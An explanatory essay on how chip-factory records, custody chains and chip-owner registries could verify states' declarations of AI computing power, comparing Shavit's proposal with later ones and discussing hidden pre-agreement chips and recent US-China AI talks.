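If states agreed to limit or disclose their AI computing power, each would have to tell the others how many AI chips it held, and the others would want evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed getting much of that evidence from chip factories. The paper describes a way to check whether companies and governments follow rules on training large AI models, and later proposals build on it.

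### A directory of every AI chip

In Shavit's scheme, AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and inspectors examine the snapshots from a random sample of chips. A clean sample proves little if the country has other chips that the inspectors don't know about. They therefore need a complete list of AI chips and their owners, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory. A group of governments would compile it in four steps:

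1. Monitors at every advanced fab establish how many AI chips the world makes.
2. Wafers, and later dies, move between companies under a chain of custody. If any go missing, the company that last held them is responsible.
3. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the group enters the chip's unique number and the owner in the directory.
4. Owners report chips that they sell or that break, and inspectors check the directory whenever they sample chips.

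Individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt, since data-center operators buy most of them.

The world total matters because a country's own list can't show whether chips are missing from it. With a world total, anyone can calculate:

Unaccounted chips = chips ever made − chips destroyed − chips whose owners can show them

If factories have made 40 million AI chips, owners have destroyed 1 million, and inspectors can confirm another 37 million, then at most 2 million chips can be hidden. Inspectors would know this limit without searching any suspicious buildings. However, the limit is only as accurate as the factory total, and it doesn't show which country has the missing chips.

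### How Shavit's assumptions have held up

Shavit assumed that advanced fabs are few and easy to identify, and counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. This still looks right, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, puts the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips below 20. But more governments are now involved. TSMC makes dies for Nvidia in Arizona and SMIC makes dies for Huawei in China, so monitors would need permission from at least Taipei, Washington and Beijing.

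Monitoring production lines may not give a total for AI chips, because most advanced wafers carry other products. The count would have to include packaging, which Shavit described as less concentrated than fabrication. That is no longer a serious problem for AI accelerators, because TSMC dominates advanced packaging too. Amkor's plant in Arizona will make packaging slightly less concentrated when it opens.

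Shavit also relied on countries detecting each other's new fabs by tracking sales of lithography equipment. As in Baker's scheme, this tracking works better for the newest scanners than for the older ones used to make Huawei's 7-nanometre chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret, and predicts that this will remain true for some years. A hidden production line inside a known fab is more plausible than a hidden fab.

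The Sophgo case is a useful test of the chain of custody. TSMC delivered two to three million dies, and its responsibility ended there. Under Shavit's rule, Sophgo would then have had to account for every die until someone else took custody of it. To hide the diversion, it would have needed either a stock of unsold accelerators or buyers willing to confirm purchases. The rule might have exposed the diversion within months. But Sophgo is in China, so unless Beijing helped enforce the rule, the only sanction would have been for TSMC to stop deliveries.

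Each chip also needs an identifier that is very hard to copy. A printed serial number would not be enough, because smugglers have reportedly copied those already. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key that could serve as the identifier, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point to serious open questions about how secure such keys are. For a registry that changes only when inspectors visit, they suggest a much simpler method: sticking glitter to the chip and photographing it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce.

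Shavit's assumption about chips already in use is the most outdated. Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. By the end of 2025 the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, and the total has probably doubled since. Any directory started now would have a large backlog of existing chips to record.

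### What later proposals ask of fabs

Scher and Thiergart make the most demanding proposal. Companies would register production plants and document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. Inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits would then confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and isn't making or shipping chips without permission. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections and a registry of chip owners as highly feasible within a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials and components, which they expect to take one to three years. All their estimates assume strong political will, so they cover the practical work but not the negotiations that would have to come first.

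In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from RAND, would pick AI chips at random and check where each one is and who owns it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspections, and possibly cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers, would support the records. They consider this less technically demanding than the other off-chip methods they describe, some of which require new monitoring devices in data centers. They say existing chips pose a challenge, but think governments could trace many of them retroactively.

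In one of the 18 interviews Baker and colleagues conducted, a person with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's mask, because software enforces approvals and several layers of staff have to sign off. A fab that falsified its records to disguise an AI die as something else would probably leave a similar trail and need a similar number of accomplices. Baker and colleagues therefore propose programmes to reward and protect whistleblowers, and consider the programmes almost ready to use. Their main doubt is whether enough people would come forward in a state that watches its employees closely.

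Harack and colleagues want a chip registry and a monitored supply chain, but they doubt that rival states would let each other inspect advanced chip production. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia stay ahead partly through trade secrets that inspectors could discover, and their home governments would treat the loss of those secrets as a security risk. Inspectors would be more welcome in data centers, where the layout and equipment reveal little. Even there, the millions of chips now in service rule out frequent full inspections. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors for an initial check, rechecks of small parts of a site, and random visits. They classify agreements that regulate data-center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort.

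They also mention, but do not develop, an arrangement that suits declarations well. Each state would take responsibility for all the AI chips within its borders and continuously demonstrate this to the others. The other states would deal with one government instead of hundreds of companies, although they would have to trust that government's control over its own firms.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would use production monitoring to support much stricter controls. It would ban the largest AI training runs and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft would also cap chip production, track new chips and stop production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, so a fab would need reliable records to stay open. The summary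 doesn't list fab inspections, but tracking chips from the moment of fabrication would seem to require people or instruments at the plant.

| Proposal | Records | Inspectors at fabs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Registers of plants and chip owners; custody records | Yes, with cameras and stock audits | Under a year for inspections and the owner registry |
| Baker and colleagues | Custody records for a random sample of chips | Not specified; inspections check the sampled chips | Simpler than their other off-chip methods, but hard for existing chips |
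| Harack and colleagues | Chip registry and supply-chain monitoring | Useful, but politically doubtful | About five years for rules on data-center computing |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Tracking of new chips | None listed | Sufficient today, according to *How to Catch a GPU* |

*How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility when it judges that chip tracking is sufficient today. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The eight proposals it compares clearly favor records over inspections. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections.

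A more recent proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), would use the factories to check compliance with agreements that ban research on better AI chips. Independent laboratories would take new chips apart and compare their performance with that of earlier chips. Declarations under such an agreement would have to describe new chips as well as count them.

### What a declaration would contain

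A state could turn these ideas into a declaration with five parts:

| Part | Content | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All AI accelerators in the country on one agreed date, by model; unpackaged dies and HBM; a list of fabs, packagers and memory plants | Once, within six months of joining |
| Production | Finished accelerators by model; good dies sent abroad for packaging | Every quarter |
| Transfers | Accelerators sent to and received from each country, by model | Every quarter, from both countries |
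| Retirements | Accelerators destroyed, with their serial numbers | Every quarter |
| Corrections | Old figure, new figure, reason and date of discovery | As soon as the state finds the error |

Factory records supply most of the production report and part of the baseline. The state would keep yields, customer names and lot records at home, where inspectors could consult them under confidentiality rules like those for nuclear plants. The declaration should list the number of chips of each model and let readers convert these into computing power, because states could otherwise argue over which number format to use in the conversion.

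The baseline has to include unpackaged dies. Huawei's stock of dies from TSMC supported its accelerator production long after deliveries had stopped. If a state left a similar stock out of its baseline, it could package the dies later without starting any new wafers, and its fab records would look normal. The baseline also has to include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for the same reason, and unsold or uninstalled accelerators, which can become a working cluster within weeks or months.

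All states should use the same baseline date. If the exporter counted its chips on December 31 and the importer on January 31, a shipment in mid-January would appear in both totals. Chips at sea on the agreed date could count toward the exporter's stock until the importer confirms their arrival.

A treaty needs rules for corrections, because even records kept in good faith contain mistakes. Suppose a state declares a baseline of 2.00 million H100-equivalents and later finds 30,000 more in a warehouse. It should raise the baseline to 2.03 million and restate every closing figure since then, while leaving the old figures visible. The treaty should impose no penalty for corrections in the first year, so that officials don't hide errors. After that, a correction that a state volunteers should count in its favour, and one that follows a question from another state should lead to an inspection.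 A state that never corrects anything deserves some suspicion, since even Epoch AI has had to revise its world total.

A state could easily cheat by falsely reporting that it had retired chips. For example, it could report 100,000 old accelerators as scrap and keep them running somewhere else. To verify retirements, inspectors would have to watch the destruction or examine the remains.

Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation among their best practices for verification. States could begin by exchanging national totals and transfers, then add production by model after a year or two, once companies had seen that the first figures stayed confidential.

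### What another state could infer

The following declaration is from an invented country with its own fab and packaging plant. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Item | First year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 |
| Domestic production | +0.60 |
| Imports | +1.40 |
| Exports | −0.20 |
| Retirements | −0.10 |
| Closing stock | 3.70 |

If the figures are true, another state learns that the country's computing power grew by 85% in a year and that domestic factories supplied 30% of the new chips. It can also estimate the effect of an embargo. Without imports, the stock would have reached only 2.30 million, assuming the same domestic production, exports and retirements.

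A state that receives a declaration can check some of the figures against its own records and those of other states. Suppose exporting countries report sending 1.46 million H100-equivalents to the declaring country, 60,000 more than it declared. Two weeks of imports amount to about 54,000, so chips still in transit could explain most of the gap. If so, those chips will appear in the next quarter's imports. A gap that persists suggests that somebody diverted a shipment. Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a similar check on domestic production.

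Adding wafer starts to the declaration would let other states forecast chip output about six months ahead. This would be the most valuable figure in the declaration to a rival that feared a sudden expansion, so the declaring state might refuse to provide it. As a compromise, the state could report wafer starts only to an international inspectorate, which would warn the other parties if starts rose faster than an agreed rate.

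The declaration would not show what the chips are used for, since a data center can use the same accelerators for weather forecasting, a chatbot or a banned training run. It also wouldn't show who uses them, since companies rent computing power across borders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users rent or control more computing power abroad than any single source supplies at home, and none of it would appear in a Chinese declaration based on territory.

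A state also can't prove that its declaration is complete. Random checks can confirm the 3.70 million chips on the list, but they can't rule out another million undeclared. Only the world total limits how many more there could be, and that limit is imprecise. In the earlier example, factories had made 40 million chips and 2 million were unaccounted for. If the factory total could be wrong by 3%, or 1.2 million, between 0.8 and 3.2 million chips could be missing.

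### Producers, importers and China

An agreement would require far more from some states than from others. Taiwan has the most important records, because TSMC makes and packages most of the world's AI accelerators there. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and Beijing objects to treating it as a state, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could bring TSMC's records into an AI agreement, though China would have to accept evidence from Taiwan's factories.

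South Korea's factory records are useful because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM. In the United States, chip designers have sales records that show how many accelerators they have sold and to whom. Those chips mostly come from Taiwan, so if the United States declared only what its own factories finished, it would report very little production even though it holds most of the world's AI chips.

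States that only import chips are in a weaker position than states that make them. Exporters' records would largely reveal an importer's holdings, so a false declaration would be easy to catch, at least for legally bought chips. Importers could not check exporters in the same way, because a country with fabs can keep chips at home without shipping them across a border. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by requiring more inspections in producing states. It could also allow chip sales only to members, which would give importers a reason to join. Baker and colleagues add that smaller states without strong intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in exposing the other's violations.

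China both imports and produces chips, and outsiders know much less about its production than about TSMC's. TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation, which lets Epoch AI estimate its wafer output. SMIC does not, so analysts must infer its output from equipment purchases, dismantled chips and reports from suppliers. Estimates differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis had forecast shipments of about four times that number.

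| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips, 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei's shipments, 2025, including those with TSMC dies | 805,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Accelerators for which SMIC would make enough dies, 2025 | Almost 1.5 million |
| ChinaTalk | All computing power from Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000–1,100,000) |

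These figures measure different things, which explains part of the gap. The SemiAnalysis die forecast ignores the shortage of memory, and ChinaTalk's figure is a total for several years. The 2025 figures are also dated, because the industry has been expanding quickly. Even so, if China had declared production of 600,000 accelerators for 2025, nobody outside the country could have confidently said whether that was true.

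A declaration would disadvantage China more than the United States. American companies publish their chip revenues, and outside researchers already estimate the American stock reasonably well, so China would learn little from the exchange. American officials would learn China's domestic output, which they could use to judge whether their export controls were working and where to tighten them.

Beijing would probably want something in return. Shavit suggests that if the American and Chinese governments agreed on permitted uses for export-controlled chips, and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, they might be able to prevent or reverse some restrictions. That would give China a reason to accept monitoring of imported chips. It would give China less reason to accept monitoring of the chips Huawei makes at home, which Chinese companies can use without American permission, yet outsiders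 most need records from Chinese factories.

### Chips hidden before the agreement

The main objection to relying on factory records is that they begin too late. An agreement signed in 2027 could require fabs to report everything they make from then on, but millions of AI chips would already exist, and a state that planned to cheat could hide some before submitting its baseline.

*How to Catch a GPU* supports this objection. It divides enforcement of an agreement into keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It finds that the search for hidden chips is the most likely of the three to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because large cooling equipment is visible from above. The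 cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it suggests that larger ones would be difficult to hide. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images found all the sites above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

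The usual reply to the problem of untracked older chips is that they matter less each year. Suppose a state hides 1 million H100-equivalents when the world has 20 million, or 5% of the total. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the hidden share falls to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. Scher and Thiergart expect newly made chips to take more than a year to replace existing ones as a large share of computing power. The hidden chips also wear out, and under a working agreement the state couldn't buy replacements. The best argument for starting factory records soon is that each year of delay lets the untracked stock grow.

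However, the reply depends on the total number of chips continuing to grow. A treaty that caps chip production, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, would stop new output from shrinking the hidden chips' share, which would remain 5% of the total until they broke down.

Hidden chips can also become more useful even as their share of total computing power falls, because AI developers find more efficient methods that need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could do after two years what would have taken 400,000 at the start. The share matters more for an agreement meant to keep the balance between two rivals, while the absolute amount matters more for one meant to prevent anyone from building a particular dangerous system. Under the second kind of agreement, hidden chips remain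 a threat for as long as they work.

Growth also increases the errors in the factory count. A 3% error in a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 600,000. Two years later, at the same rate of growth, the total would be 125 million and a 3% error would be 3.75 million. By then, new chips missing from the accounts would be a bigger problem than the chips hidden at the start, unless the directory tracked every chip by number.

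Another weakness in the objection is that companies already have records of past production and sales. An agreement could require fabs, packagers and designers to hand over data from before it took effect. Accelerators sold in 2022 are a tiny share of the stock, so records going back to the start of that year would cover almost all of it. They would show how many chips each buyer first received, though not where the chips are now. Inspectors could then ask the buyer to produce the chips or explain what happened to them.

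Nuclear inspectors have used old production records to check declarations. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium from a plant that had run for years without inspection. IAEA inspectors used the plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and found the declaration consistent with the records. South Africa's full cooperation made a large difference. By contrast, North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites.

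Inspectors checking a chip count would lack the kind of physical evidence that exposed North Korea. Plutonium production leaves radioactive traces that can be dated years later, but an accelerator removed from a data center leaves only paperwork and perhaps an empty rack. If a state destroyed its records and moved the chips, inspectors would depend on the exporter's copy, which exists outside the buyer's control for chips from TSMC but not for chips that China made for itself.

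*How to Catch a GPU* also points out that good production records would help even if the baseline were wrong. Once every new chip is recorded, a state can no longer add to its hidden stock, so inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Official talks so far

Governments have not publicly reached the point of using factory records in international declarations. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly, with the White House calling the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement calling it AI. *U.S. and China agree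 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House plans for the dialogue to meet by November.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He was describing what he expected from the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. He also referred to the agreed channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

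Neither the September statements quoted by ChinaTechNews nor Bessent's reported remarks mention chip production or declarations of computing power. Governments can exchange testing methods and report accidents without counting each other's chips.
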